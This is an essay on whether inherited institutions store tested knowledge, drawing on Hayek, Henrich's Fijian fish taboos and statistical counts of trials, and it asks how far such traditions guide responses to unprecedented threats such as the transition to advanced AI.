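# Does Cultural Evolution Need Repeated Trials and Stable Environments? Inherited Institutions and Unprecedented Threats

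## The claim that traditions store tested knowledge

Cultural evolution is change in the practices, beliefs and rules that people learn from one another. People do things in different ways, and some ways spread while others die out. Several economists and anthropologists conclude that inherited customs and institutions contain knowledge that nobody worked out, and perhaps nobody could have, because many generations kept what served them and dropped what did not. An inherited institution is a rule, custom, law or organisation whose present form owes more to past selection and adjustment than to one deliberate design. Examples include English common law and a village rule about which fish to eat. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) gave the idea its best-known political form, and much of the evidence comes from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues.

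### How a practice evolves

*Cultural Evolution* (Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2015) lists three conditions for evolution of any kind: individuals vary, the variation passes from one individual to another (transmission), and some variants survive and spread better than others (selection). Both genes and culture meet these conditions, though people copy culture loosely, and from peers and unrelated elders as well as parents.

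Suppose a young hunter decides how long to make his arrows by averaging the arrow lengths of the three most successful hunters in his community. This process involves variation, inheritance and selection, even though nothing is replicated exactly. Arrow lengths differ because people copy imperfectly, the young hunter gets his length from older men, and he selects by choosing those three men to copy. If everybody learns this way and some length is best for hunting, the community's arrows will, under many conditions, converge on it without anyone needing to know aerodynamics.

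The young hunter is engaged in social learning, which means acquiring a behaviour by copying others or being taught. If he had cut arrows of every length and shot them all, that would have been individual learning, which means finding out for oneself what works and usually takes effort or involves risk. Each hunt is a trial, meaning an episode in which people use a practice to handle a task or a danger, and the result can affect whether they keep or copy it. A hunt that could not change anyone's arrows or anyone's opinion of whom to imitate would not be a trial in this sense.

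### Hayek's version

Hayek was mainly interested in rules of conduct, such as respecting property, being honest, keeping contracts and trading with strangers. *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell, 2000) summarises his account of how such rules spread. On this account, groups adopted them for unrecorded and possibly accidental reasons. The groups whose rules happened to work grew in numbers and wealth, and their rules spread with them. Hayek called this "a process of winnowing and sifting". The usual name today is cultural group selection, the spread of a group's rules because groups with those rules survive, grow or attract imitators more than others do.

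Hayek thought that people dislike many traditional rules and usually don't understand what they achieve. The rules are largely prohibitions, and they conflict with instincts that suited life in small bands, such as solidarity with one's own group and suspicion of outsiders. Since people's approval could hardly explain why such rules last, Hayek looked for the explanation in what happened to the groups that kept them.

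Hayek's theory of cultural evolution is the most disputed part of his work. The main complaints Caldwell lists are that the theory leaves too little room for improving institutions on purpose, that selection among groups fits poorly with Hayek's own insistence on explaining social facts through the choices of individuals, and that biologists have discredited group selection on grounds that also count against it in the social sciences. Hayek himself claimed less for social evolution than some of his admirers do. He thought it had no known goal and was not guaranteed to make people more satisfied.

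### Copying without understanding

The version that Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich developed does not require competition between groups. It begins with the puzzle that imitation takes less effort than learning for oneself, yet this alone does not help a population adapt. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich 2011) explains why. While imitators are few, they do well by using other people's discoveries, and their numbers grow. But as they become more common, more of them copy people who copied other people, and the original information goes out of date. Their numbers stop growing when they do no better than those who learn for themselves. At that point the population is, on average, no better off than if nobody had ever imitated anyone.

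Copying must therefore do something more, and Boyd and colleagues suggest three possibilities. People can rely on their own observation where the evidence is clear and copy where it is not. Small improvements can accumulate, since each generation starts from where the last one stopped. And learners can copy the successful people around them, which spreads whatever made those people successful even if no one knows what it was. For example, a man sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. It is thicker, tapers less, and has a different plait in its sinew. He copies all three features and ends up with a better bow, without knowing that only the plait made the difference.

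People also copy those whom others respect, and they copy what most people around them do. Over generations this can produce useful practices even though nobody who follows them knows why they work. Henrich calls this causal opacity. His standard example is the long processing that removes cyanide from cassava. He concludes that "cultural evolution is often much smarter than we are" in a passage of his 2016 book *The Secret of Our Success*, reprinted in University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*.

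Two historical cases provide a rough test of this claim. Sir John Franklin's expedition of 1845 was the best-equipped in the history of British polar exploration. Ice trapped it at King William Island in the Arctic, and every man died, although the area was rich in game and the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen wintered on the same island in 1903 and 1904, learned from the Netsilik about clothing, seal hunting and dog sleds, and survived. Among the Polar Inuit of Greenland, an epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors remembered that such things had existed but went without them for some forty years, until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them.

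These cases are good evidence that clever individuals cannot quickly rebuild what a culture has accumulated, but much weaker evidence that any particular tradition is worth keeping. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that people who will adopt common practices against their own judgment will also adopt useless and harmful ones, so long as the harm is not obvious.

### The Fijian fish taboos

Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied this process in unusual detail in three villages on Yasawa, an outer island of Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of these fish carry ciguatera toxins. A microscopic organism that lives among seaweed produces the toxins, which build up along the food chain, so large predators tend to carry the most. Poisoning causes diarrhoea, weakness and burning sensations on the skin. It can last for months and occasionally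 kills. The toxins can also harm a fetus and pass to an infant in breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent had been poisoned at least once.

Women on Yasawa observe taboos on certain species while pregnant or breastfeeding. Researchers asked 70 mothers about 17 foods. About 87 per cent or more reported a pregnancy taboo on each of five animals: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. Most also named red snapper without prompting. Moray, barracuda, rock cod and snapper are among the most notorious carriers of ciguatera, while sharks and turtles are moderately toxic. Hardly anyone avoided staples such as yams and cassava. The taboos also require a sacrifice, since the forbidden species made up about 17 per cent of the spear-fishing catch by weight and villagers prize both turtle and moray.

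To see whether the taboos reduce poisoning, the team asked 75 women about every pregnancy and every case of fish poisoning they could recall. Outside pregnancy and breastfeeding, the women's chance of poisoning was 7 per cent a year. During pregnancy it was 4.3 per cent, and during breastfeeding 2.7 per cent. Henrich and Henrich summarise this as a reduction of 30 per cent in pregnancy and 60 per cent in breastfeeding. The 30 per cent figure is cautious, since it fits the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, after the early sickness that puts many women off all fish.

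It is unclear how much of the drop the taboos explain, because nearly every woman keeps them and there was no group of taboo-breakers to compare. The study compares the same women at different times of life, so anything else that changes with pregnancy could contribute. Henrich and Henrich say that the figures do not settle the matter. The low rate of poisoning among breastfeeding women supports the taboos' effect, since it is the lowest of all even though these women need more food and report craving fish. The figures cover only poisoning in mothers, not the health of their babies.

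Most of the women had learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third mentioned elders, and almost a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" whom the villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned their own experience, probably because poisoning during pregnancy is far too rare for anyone to work out which fish harm a fetus. The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant, and at a poisoning rate of 7 per cent a year, fewer than one in five would be poisoned even once in that time.

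The supplement to the study, *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (2010), uses a toy model to show how copying could still lead people to the right list. The model has twenty foods, ten good and ten bad. Eating a good one slightly raises the chance that others will copy you, because you look healthier and more successful, and eating a bad one slightly lowers it. Over generations the population moves towards eating the good foods and avoiding the bad ones. Mistakes persist longest about the foods that matter least. On Yasawa, for example, about a fifth of the women avoided harmless freshwater eel in pregnancy, probably because it looks like moray. The model works only because bad foods cause harm often enough to affect who looks healthy.

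The women's explanations varied far more than their behaviour. The Scholar's Stage's *Tradition is smarter than you are* quotes Henrich's later account of the interviews. Many women said they did not know why they avoided these fish and found the question odd. Some said it was "custom". Others said that shark would give the baby rough skin and moray would give it smelly joints.

Popular retellings make the women sound more ignorant than they were, and the taboos more decisive. The villagers have a name, *ika gaga* or "poison fish", for a group that includes moray, snapper, barracuda and rock cod, and the women agreed that the forbidden foods would hurt the baby, though not on how. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* records people elsewhere in the country naming toxic species and the reefs and seasons in which to be wary of them. Shark and turtle are the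 clearer case of causal opacity, because Yasawans avoid them in pregnancy without counting them as poison fish. The taboos reduce poisoning by a few percentage points a year, a less dramatic effect than in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Henrich's book, which imagines a sceptical Fijian girl who breaks the taboo and whose child then has birth defects. The benefit is worthwhile, but it is small and steady, so selection needs many births to pick it out.

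### From taboos to planning

The claim that traditions store tested knowledge supports a political argument for leaving inherited institutions mostly in place and letting people adjust them piece by piece. A planner who redesigns an institution has to work from reasons that people can state, but if useful practices are often opaque, those reasons are a poor guide to what the practices do. An official who asked why pregnant women may not eat shark would be told that it gives babies rough skin, and might sensibly abolish the rule. The protection it provided would then be lost, and any replacement would be untested.

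In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander reads Henrich as support for evolved institutions over ones planned from above. The Scholar's Stage connects Henrich's work to that of the political scientist James C. Scott, who traced many disasters to states that eliminated local practices their officials could not understand.

Hayek also argued against planning on the grounds that prices carry information that comes into being only as people trade, so no central office could ever collect it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* sets out this argument at length. The argument at issue here is the one from tested rules, which, unlike the argument about prices, depends on a long history. It is a reason to rely on step-by-step adjustment by existing institutions rather than on a designed AI plan, meaning a deliberate scheme for how the transition to advanced AI should go. Courts,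 markets and legislatures have coped with many new technologies, while a scheme that a few people drew up recently is untested.

The argument has gaps even as a general case for tradition. Hayek accepted that common law sometimes needs legislation to supplement it. The Scholar's Stage points out that some customs must be accidents of inheritance, and that we cannot tell these from the useful ones. A tradition can also survive selection without being true or just.

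A different objection matters more for unprecedented dangers. Selection can build up knowledge only of what has happened often enough, under conditions that still hold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pressed this objection for threats to humanity's survival. Hayek conceded as much when he described habits and institutions as "adaptations to past experience". Where there has been no such experience, an old institution may hold no relevant knowledge.

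The objection does not condemn inherited institutions wholesale, since many dangers do recur and many conditions do last. It calls for checks, case by case, and a designed AI plan has to face them as well:

1. Find what the argument for the institution assumes about the danger and its surroundings.
2. Count the trials behind the rule.
3. Compare the pace of change with the pace at which people learn and adjust.
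4. Look for practices that no longer fit their environment.
5. Ask how often the danger returns, and who survives a failure to learn from it.
6. Where trials are missing, test whatever might stand in for them.

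## Find what the argument assumes

If selection can store knowledge only of what has happened before, everything depends on what counts as having happened before. No two events are alike in every respect, and people who follow an old rule meet something new every day. A defender of inherited rules could be assuming any of three things:

1. The same event must recur. A rule helps only against dangers that have already appeared in the same form.
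2. The same kind of situation must recur. The details may be new, so long as the case belongs to a class that people have met before.
3. Some general feature of the world must persist. Even the kind of situation may be new, so long as the rule rests on something about people or their surroundings that has not changed.

The fish taboos of Yasawa show how the three readings differ. On the same-event reading, the taboo on moray eels would be worthless, because no woman meets the same eel twice. The taboo works because morays as a class tend to carry the toxin, which fits the same-kind reading. A hypothetical broader rule, that a pregnant woman should eat only what her grandmother ate, illustrates the general-feature reading. It might protect her even from a poisonous fish that nobody on the island had ever seen, provided that familiar foods remained safer on the whole than strange ones.

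### The pocket knife

Hayek came closest to answering the question in the second volume (1976) of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, where he compared a group's rules of conduct to a pocket knife packed for a walking tour. The walker has no particular use for the knife in mind, but he knows what tends to come up on walks. Hayek thought the rules were likewise "adaptations to kinds of situations which past experience has shown to recur".

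That is almost word for word the same-kind reading. But in the next sentence Hayek says the rules contain "knowledge of certain general features of the environment, not knowledge of particular facts", which is the general-feature reading. He does not separate the two, and for most purposes he did not need to. String, bread and branches turn up on walks because the world is full of things that a blade will cut. The difference between the readings matters only when the walker meets a kind of situation that no walker has met before.

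Hayek's account of how the knowledge gets into the rules favours the same-kind reading. A group learns from experience that some kinds of situation are more probable than others, and trial and error turns that experience into rules. People need not remember the events or be able to describe the kind of situation, and they retain only a sense that it is important to observe the rule. On this account, a kind of situation that had never arisen could not have influenced which rules survived. An old rule might still help with it, but only by luck or because the new situation shares some general feature with the old ones.

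The passage also makes this check harder. Hayek denied that anyone could reconstruct a whole system of rules, because nobody knows all the experiences that formed it, so nobody can look up the kinds of situation that a given rule evolved to meet. But he accepted that people can study what one rule does within the rest of the system, judge how well it does it, and try to improve it. In practice, then, the check means working out what the rule does, listing the situations in which it does it, and asking whether the new danger is one of them. The answer may be wrong, as it would be for an official who believed the shark taboo was about rough skin.

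Hayek wanted rules to be general because he saw them as a device for coping with ignorance. He gives the example of mothers with desperately ill children, who could never agree on whose child the doctor should see first. Beforehand, though, they would readily agree that he should visit the children in whatever regular order makes him most efficient, because none of them would know who would gain.

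But although these mothers don't know whose child will be worst placed, they do know that children fall ill and that a doctor can't be everywhere. Rules that work well when people don't know which case will come up next may not work at all when nobody knows that such cases exist.

### Judges and wholly new circumstances

English common law was Hayek's favourite example of law that grew without a designer, and it rules out the same-event reading. In *The Changing Concept of Law*, a chapter of the first volume (1973), he points out that the situation of the parties to a dispute is always unique in some respects, and the judge has to draw a principle that covers it from the precedents. Hayek quotes the eighteenth-century judge Lord Mansfield, who held that the common law consists of general principles and that the cases only illustrate them. Such principles are abstract in that they refer to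 a few relevant circumstances and ignore the rest.

The principles still depend on repetition. Hayek presumes that they have guided people's expectations "in many similar situations in the past". The judge must decide what the parties could reasonably have expected of each other, and they could have expected only what established practice had taught them. Without established practice, the judge has much less basis for that decision.

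A few pages later Hayek explains why law that has grown in this way sometimes needs correction by legislation. He calls case law "in some respects a sort of one-way street", because judges who have taken it far in one direction often cannot turn back when the results prove bad. A judge who reversed a settled rule would be unjust to people who had relied on it, whereas a legislature can announce a new rule before anyone has to obey it. Hayek also thought that whole areas of law, such as those governing master and servant or landlord and tenant, had become biased because the judges had long come almost entirely from the masters and landlords.

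Hayek gives novelty a single sentence, writing that the growth of law through judicial decisions is necessarily gradual and may prove too slow to adapt the law to "wholly new circumstances". He gave more weight to the injustice of changing rules after the fact, and he named the class background of judges as probably the most frequent reason for radical change. He also conceded only that grown law might adapt too late, not that it would have nothing to offer. Even so, the best-known defender of evolved rules recognised that they have a limit in new circumstances, which is the same limit the objection is about.

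His description of the courts implies a further limit, which he does not connect with novelty. A judge hears a case only after the parties have acted and one of them has been disappointed, so case law can address a new kind of harm only after somebody has suffered it and can sue. This is tolerable for a new type of fraud, since the first victims are few and the courts can compensate them.

### Adapting to what nobody foresaw

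In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek seems to reverse the objection. He describes all evolution, cultural as well as biological, as "a process of continuous adaptation to unforeseeable events". He adds that competition led people "unwittingly to respond to novel situations". If that is right, evolved institutions handle novelty well and planners handle it badly.

But in Hayek's account, groups adapt after the event. Something unforeseen occurs, some groups happen to have changed their rules in a way that suits it, and those groups prosper. He writes that complex structures "carry within themselves a means of correction", but something must go wrong before it can be corrected. His account doesn't imply that the rules in force before the event were suited to it.

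People who rely on inherited institutions may therefore be making either of two claims. They may mean that the existing rules already fit the new danger, which assumes that the danger is of a familiar kind or leaves some general feature of the world in place. Or they may mean that the process that produced the old rules will produce suitable new ones, which requires no precedent but does require time and survivors who can learn from the failures.

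The process sometimes works on problems that are new to everyone involved. Boyd and colleagues describe the history of the kayak keel in West Greenland. Inuit hunters used to paddle hard towards a seal or whale, pick up the harpoon and throw it straight over the bow. When firearms arrived, this method failed because the kayak veered off course before a hunter could pick up his gun and aim. For a time, hunters could use guns only from land or ice floes.

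In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, but it did nothing useful. He then fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, perhaps because of his reputation. They made the plates badly and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to hold the kayak steady. Small improvements over the next fifty years produced the modern keel.

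Reimer had no existing custom to follow for shooting from a kayak. Through tradition, he did have an excellent boat, a detailed knowledge of the animals, and neighbours who copied successful men. Only one thing in his world had changed, and his failures left him with little worse than a noisy boat. His case is evidence against the view that cultural evolution can do nothing about a new problem, but it is much weaker evidence that the answer will be there when the problem arrives.

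### How much change the anthropologists allow

The work of Boyd, Richerson and Henrich belongs to a different tradition from Hayek's, although Diatrope's *Review of A Different Kind of Animal*, on a later book by Boyd, notes that the biologist H. Allen Orr has compared the two. Their models start from an environment that varies, so the criticism sometimes made of such theories, that they assume a stable environment, is too simple here. Copied information goes out of date as the environment changes, and it can also come from the wrong place if somebody along the chain of imitation has moved.

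In *Not by Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd (2004) go further and argue that the human capacity for culture evolved because it helped people adapt to the rapidly fluctuating climates of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. According to Irons's summary of the theory in *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, imitating one's neighbours produces suitable behaviour more readily than genetic evolution or learning for oneself.

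In the models of Boyd and colleagues, though, people come to ignore their own evidence and follow common practice only "if the environment is not too variable". The phrase sets no threshold, but the reasoning is that conditions may change too fast for genes to keep up, yet must change slowly enough for what the elders learned to remain mostly true.

The theory also needs repeated cases, however slowly the environment changes. Copying the best archer's bow spreads the right features only if those features reliably correlate with success, and a reliable correlation takes many archers and many shots. If a danger has never struck, nobody has done well or badly against it, so there is no success to copy.

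This puts the anthropologists closer to the same-kind reading than Hayek is. Their examples are bows, parkas and ways of processing food, which solve particular local problems, whereas Hayek's are honesty and respect for property, which apply almost everywhere. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution*, Henrich says culture provides "prebuilt solutions to problems". When the economist Tyler Cowen asked him what the internet would do to society, he said he expected faster innovation in the short term. Pressed on why productivity growth had slowed anyway, he said he would want a much longer view and joked, "Ask me in 200 years." The theory does, however, explain practices in retrospect.

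The environment in which a rule has worked includes the other rules around it. Henrich also warned in the interview that an institution can fail just because it is moved to another society. He said that Western-style institutions cause trouble in developing countries where life depends on complex kinship, because they do not fit the family institutions already there.

### How far the objection reaches

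Neither Hayek nor the anthropologists hold the same-event view, so a critic who attributes it to them doesn't refute their actual position. The objection would succeed on that reading, because almost every danger differs from earlier ones in some detail, and inherited rules would therefore be useless nearly everywhere.

The texts best support the same-kind reading, under which the objection succeeds whenever a danger falls outside every kind that people have met. The dispute is then about how to classify dangers, and either side can choose a description that suits its case. Any danger has thousands of precedents if it is described as "a new thing that might hurt people", and none if it is described in enough detail. A sensible way to define the kind is by what makes the rule work. If ciguatera began to turn up in a small fish that the Yasawan taboos do not cover, "poisonous seafood" would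 describe both the old danger and the new one, but the taboos would not protect people from the new one.

The objection is weakest against the general-feature reading. Hayek based much of his defence of property and free exchange on the claim that no person or office can know all the facts on which a large society depends. That claim can still be true when a danger is entirely new. So a critic who points out that a danger is new must also show either that it changes the general feature or that the feature has no bearing on whether the danger does harm.

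Relying on very general features makes the defender's position more secure, but rules that rest on such features give only very general help. They can be useful in many situations and, for the same reason, may not suit a particular emergency. The dispersal of knowledge may be a good reason not to put one office in charge of everything, but it doesn't help anyone identify a poisonous fish. The last of the six checks covers whether abstract rules can do more than this against a new danger.

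### Does survival show that a rule works?

The argument so far assumes that lasting rules helped the people who kept them. Critics accuse Hayek of assuming this too, and of then assuming that whatever helped in the past must be good now. They call this the Panglossian fallacy, after the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that everything is for the best.

Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, collects the charges against Hayek. The philosopher John Gray took Hayek to mean that a tradition's mere persistence suggests that it is useful. Martin De Vlieghere read him as holding that an institution's longevity proves its value. The economist Joseph Stiglitz thought it nonsensical to accept whatever evolution produces. Hayek gave grounds for such criticism early in *The Fatal Conceit*, where he writes that humankind owes its existence to a form of conduct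 "of proven effectiveness".

Ulrich Witt, an economist who admired the book, makes a more careful version of the complaint in *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*. He found the book convincing as a plea for intellectual modesty, but he thought one of its factual assumptions, that inferior rules cannot survive, was untrue. Where all the competing groups are weak, harmful rules can last for hundreds or thousands of years because no stronger group displaces them. Witt concluded that people need to use reason to evaluate changes to their rules. Otherwise they must wait for what he called the "hard test of group selection", which can do great damage.

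Witt's objection applies even in a stable environment, where a rule may have been bad for a thousand years. Boyd and colleagues suggest that this can also happen because the habit of copying prestigious people can reinforce itself and escalate. They think it may explain why some people risk their lives to climb icy peaks or seek perfection in celibate seclusion.

Whitman defends Hayek in two ways, first by quoting him. Hayek wrote that it would be wrong to conclude that evolved rules always help the people who follow them to survive and multiply. He denied that long survival makes a tradition good, any more than it gives cockroaches moral value. He also thought that governments had often used force to interfere with the selection of rules, and that this was reason enough to keep examining the results.

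Whitman's second defence, which matters more here, is that even biological evolution does not produce perfect adaptation, so a theory of culture modelled on it need not predict it either. The case for perfection assumes that selection has had unlimited time, so that every useful variant has had a chance to be selected, and that the environment stays the same and does not respond to what evolves. If the environment changes, a species has only the time between changes to adapt. Whitman quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith: "Species lag behind a changing environment."

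New traits can also change the environment that selects them. A second trait may then replace the first, a third may replace the second, and the first may return and replace the third. In that case, it is unclear what the best adaptation would be.

Whitman adds that rules have to pass two kinds of selection. They must appeal to the people who might adopt them, and they must not do so much damage that their adherents die out. These requirements can conflict. Birth rates fell in Europe after industrialisation because women learned from one another to prefer smaller families. Having fewer children was a disadvantage in purely biological terms, but the practice spread, and it survived partly because better sanitation and food kept the population growing. The spread of a practice may therefore be better evidence that people like it than that it helps them survive.

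Denis (2002) rejected this defence in *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?*, arguing that the passages Whitman cites confirm the charge when read in context. He connects Hayek's support for laissez-faire with a theory of group selection that he considers mistaken. Whitman answered him, and Denis responded again in *Hayek's panglossian evolutionary theory*. Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "Panglossian", which Denis argues needs clarifying. Whitman seems right that the idea of cultural evolution doesn't commit anyone to the view that old rules are the best possible. It is less clear that Hayek always remembered this when he argued for markets.

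But Whitman's defence weakens the case for relying on tradition against something new. He clears Hayek by denying that real environments are stable and that selection has had long enough to work. Without those assumptions, a rule's age doesn't guarantee that it fits present conditions, let alone conditions that have never existed. Hayek is left with a presumption in favour of existing rules. He wrote that an understanding of cultural evolution will tend to "shift the benefit of the doubt to established rules", so that the burden of proof lies on reformers. This is reasonable when a rule has often met the kind of problem at hand. Otherwise, the rule's survival is hardly evidence either way, and it is difficult to see why the reformer should carry the burden alone.

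Hayek did not treat age as decisive. The small-band instincts of solidarity and sharing are far older than the law of contract, yet he regarded them as a threat to modern society when people apply them beyond small groups. Witt also disputed this, in *Friedrich Hayek: Libertarian Hero or Ideologue?* (2015). He pointed out that some ten to twelve thousand years of farming lay between the small bands and modern markets, and that great inequalities of wealth in this period helped despots and feudal lords take away people's liberties. He thought egalitarian feelings may still be useful because they help ordinary people combine against the powerful. The age of the instincts could not settle this disagreement, so both men had to argue about what the instincts do under present conditions.

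## Count the trials behind the rule

A rule's age is a poor measure of how much it has been tested. If a river floods badly once every two centuries, a flood rule that a village has kept for a thousand years has had about five trials, while a new hand-washing rule in a large hospital gets more than that on the first morning it is used.

We can roughly count the trials by multiplying the number of separate groups by the number of times each one faced the danger. We count both the groups that followed the rule and those that did something else, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the rule with. We then exclude episodes whose results could not have changed what anyone did afterwards. Which episodes we exclude depends on how the rule spread. Groups without the rule may have died out, neighbours may have copied it, or a council may have discussed and adopted it, and these processes involve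 very different amounts of testing.

### When groups die out

Hayek's winnowing is easiest to picture where groups with bad rules disappear. In *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?*, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' accounts of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast this could work. Their best-documented case was the Mae Enga, a highland people among whom about 35 per cent of men died of causes related to war. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that about 18 per cent of Mae Enga clans died out in each 25-year generation, and that the rate among the New Guinea peoples in the study ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. Soltis and his colleagues concluded that, at these rates, a trait that helped groups survive would take about 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them.

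A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose one clan in ten has a rule that protects it completely, the other clans die out at the median rate, and surviving clans of both kinds replace them in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the rule to clans without it then grows by a fifth each generation. That ratio must grow 81-fold for the rule to spread from one clan in ten to nine in ten, which takes 24 generations, or 600 years. If the rule only halves a clan's risk, the same change takes about 1,150 years. At the lowest extinction rate in the data, it would take about 6,800 years even with complete protection.

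The estimate's arithmetic is sound, but it assumes favourable conditions, in which clans differ in the rule in question. Turchin points out that clans are the smallest of several units, and that although they often die out, whole peoples in New Guinea rarely do. The island still has more than a thousand languages, which he takes as a sign that its peoples seldom displaced one another. If every clan of a people shares a rule, the death of one clan doesn't select for or against it, so we have to count the much rarer deaths of whole peoples.

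"Extinction" also means something milder here than in biology. A beaten clan usually scattered, and its members joined other clans where they had relatives. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that this can still select among cultures, because refugees tend to conform to their hosts' customs and their hosts punish them if they do not. But they acknowledge that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs the winners had and the losers lacked. We can therefore count the opportunities for selection without knowing whether any particular rule benefited from them.

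The Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of the southern Sudan, provide a case where the winning custom is known. The Nuer had bridewealth customs (rules about what a groom's family pays the bride's) that held larger tribes together, so they could put more men into a fight. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, they expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense. This is good evidence that a marriage rule can decide a conflict between peoples, but it tests the rule on only one pair of peoples, even though they fought many times.

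### When groups copy their neighbours

Norms can spread without one group defeating another in war, if people can see that their neighbours are better off and imitate them. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) extends a standard model of imitation within one population to a set of neighbouring groups. In the extended model, norms that benefit a group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions, and good norms from different places can combine in one group.

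In *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, Collins describes the model's example, a norm about drinking. Drinking does harm in the long run, but some people drink anyway because they care little about the future. A group can remain stuck with a bad norm because each person's best choice depends on what everyone else is doing. If its members can see a more successful group nearby, some of them copy it, and once enough have done so, the new norm can sustain itself. Collins asks whether this is group selection, since the norm seems to spread within the copying group only if individuals gain by adopting it. We can count trials without settling that question, as long as we know whose experience people were copying.

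Fast copying makes it easy to overcount the trials behind a rule. If one village has a good decade under an irrigation rule and ten others then adopt it, eleven villages follow the rule, but only one village's decade supports it. The other ten add no evidence until they have tried the rule themselves.

Some of the most successful institutions in history have had few independent beginnings. Richerson and Boyd (2001), in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, count at least seven independent origins of farming and perhaps ten of the state, the earliest in Mesopotamia about 5,500 years ago. States have competed with stateless neighbours many times, so there is plenty of evidence that a state can defeat a tribe. There is much less evidence about other ways to organise a large society, because most societies acquired their complex institutions from the same few originals.

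Copying can also go wrong. Steele (1987), in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection*, objects that people almost never imitate the whole of another culture. They copy the parts they believe explain its success, and they may be mistaken. His extreme case is the Pacific cargo cults, whose members copied Western practices because they misunderstood where Western wealth came from. People also copy less successful groups. Lowland Scots, for example, took up the clans and plaids of the poorer Highlanders. When a society adopts only part of another's system, the trials that the whole system passed may not be evidence that the part works on its own.

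### When people choose

Steele put three questions to Hayek that anyone who appeals to selection should be able to answer: when it happened, how the winning groups won, and how narrowly to define the practices it selected. He found that Hayek gave different answers in different places. Sometimes selection seems to have happened in prehistory and to explain how small bands became trading societies. Sometimes it is still going on, as when Hayek predicts that whole nations will decline because they chose the wrong values. Groups win by having more children, by conquest, or by attracting imitators.

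Steele thought each answer had problems. Prehistoric bands may have been separate enough and rigid enough for selection to work on them, but nobody can observe them now. Population growth is a doubtful sign of success, since for much of history cities could not maintain their populations without migrants from the countryside. Conquerors often adopt the culture of the people they conquer, as in Normandy, where the grandchildren of the Scandinavians who seized it spoke only Norman French.

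Steele's best example is England, the case that matters most to Hayek's admirers. English institutions developed over centuries, but, as Steele puts it, "There were not thousands of separate Englands", with the failures dying off for reasons that no one understood. England's institutions changed because people improvised on the basis of their theories, factions fought, and statesmen responded to events abroad. Steele regards this as a different kind of evolution, trial and error by people who think about what they are doing. He attributes this idea to David Hume, Adam Ferguson and Carl Menger, whom Hayek claimed as forerunners.

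*Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, 2024) describes a simple model of such change. Somebody proposes a new rule and recruits supporters, while others defend the old one, whose benefits and drawbacks are better known. The new rule replaces the old one when its supporters hold the balance of power, so attitudes may shift gradually for years before the law changes all at once, as happened with same-sex marriage. A rule adopted this way may have many trials behind it, if its supporters studied places that already had it, or it may have none.

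When people have repeatedly amended an old institution, the trials behind an amended part should be counted from the last amendment that changed how it deals with the danger. A constitution may be more than two centuries old while the emergency powers under it date from the last crisis. Steele objected to Hayek's account of judge-made law on similar grounds, arguing that a new decision does not inherit the testing of the old ones just because a judge can fit both under one principle. He thought that even the unamended rules lose the support of their past testing, because they now belong to a different system. That goes too far, since a change in patent law hardly affects the law of trespass, but he is right about the part that changed.

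### How many trials are enough

Suppose a town can choose between two rules for storing grain. The store spoils in 1 per cent of years under the first rule and in 2 per cent under the second. Over a long enough period, more people will die under the second rule. How many years would it take anyone to notice the difference?

Statisticians usually ask how many cases would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, using a test that raises a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time when there is none. For failure rates *p* and *q*, the number needed under each rule is roughly

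7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

For 1 and 2 per cent, this comes to about 2,300 years of storage under each rule. One town would need all that time to test only one rule. A hundred towns, half using each rule, could test both in about 46 years if their luck was independent.

Large differences show up with far fewer cases. About 200 cases of each rule are enough to tell a 10 per cent failure rate from a 20 per cent one, and 17 are enough to tell 10 per cent from 50. Trial and error is therefore good at removing rules that fail badly and often, but poor at choosing between two rules that both nearly always work, as most rules against rare disasters do.

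People in Yasawa could plausibly have learned their fish taboos from repeated trials. Detecting the drop in poisoning during pregnancy, from 7 to 4.3 per cent a year, takes about 1,140 combined years of pregnancy at each level of risk. That is the experience of some 420 women, which a few villages could accumulate over several generations.

Selection can favour the better rule on much less evidence than a significance test requires, but it will be wrong more often. After a hundred years of each grain rule, there is about an 18 per cent chance that the worse one will have the better record, and a 21 per cent chance of a tie. If people copied whichever town had done better, the worse rule would often spread. The figure of 2,300 is best read as a guide to how much people can learn from a history. Someone who defends a rule meant to prevent rare failures, but can point to only thirty episodes,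 is relying on something other than the record.

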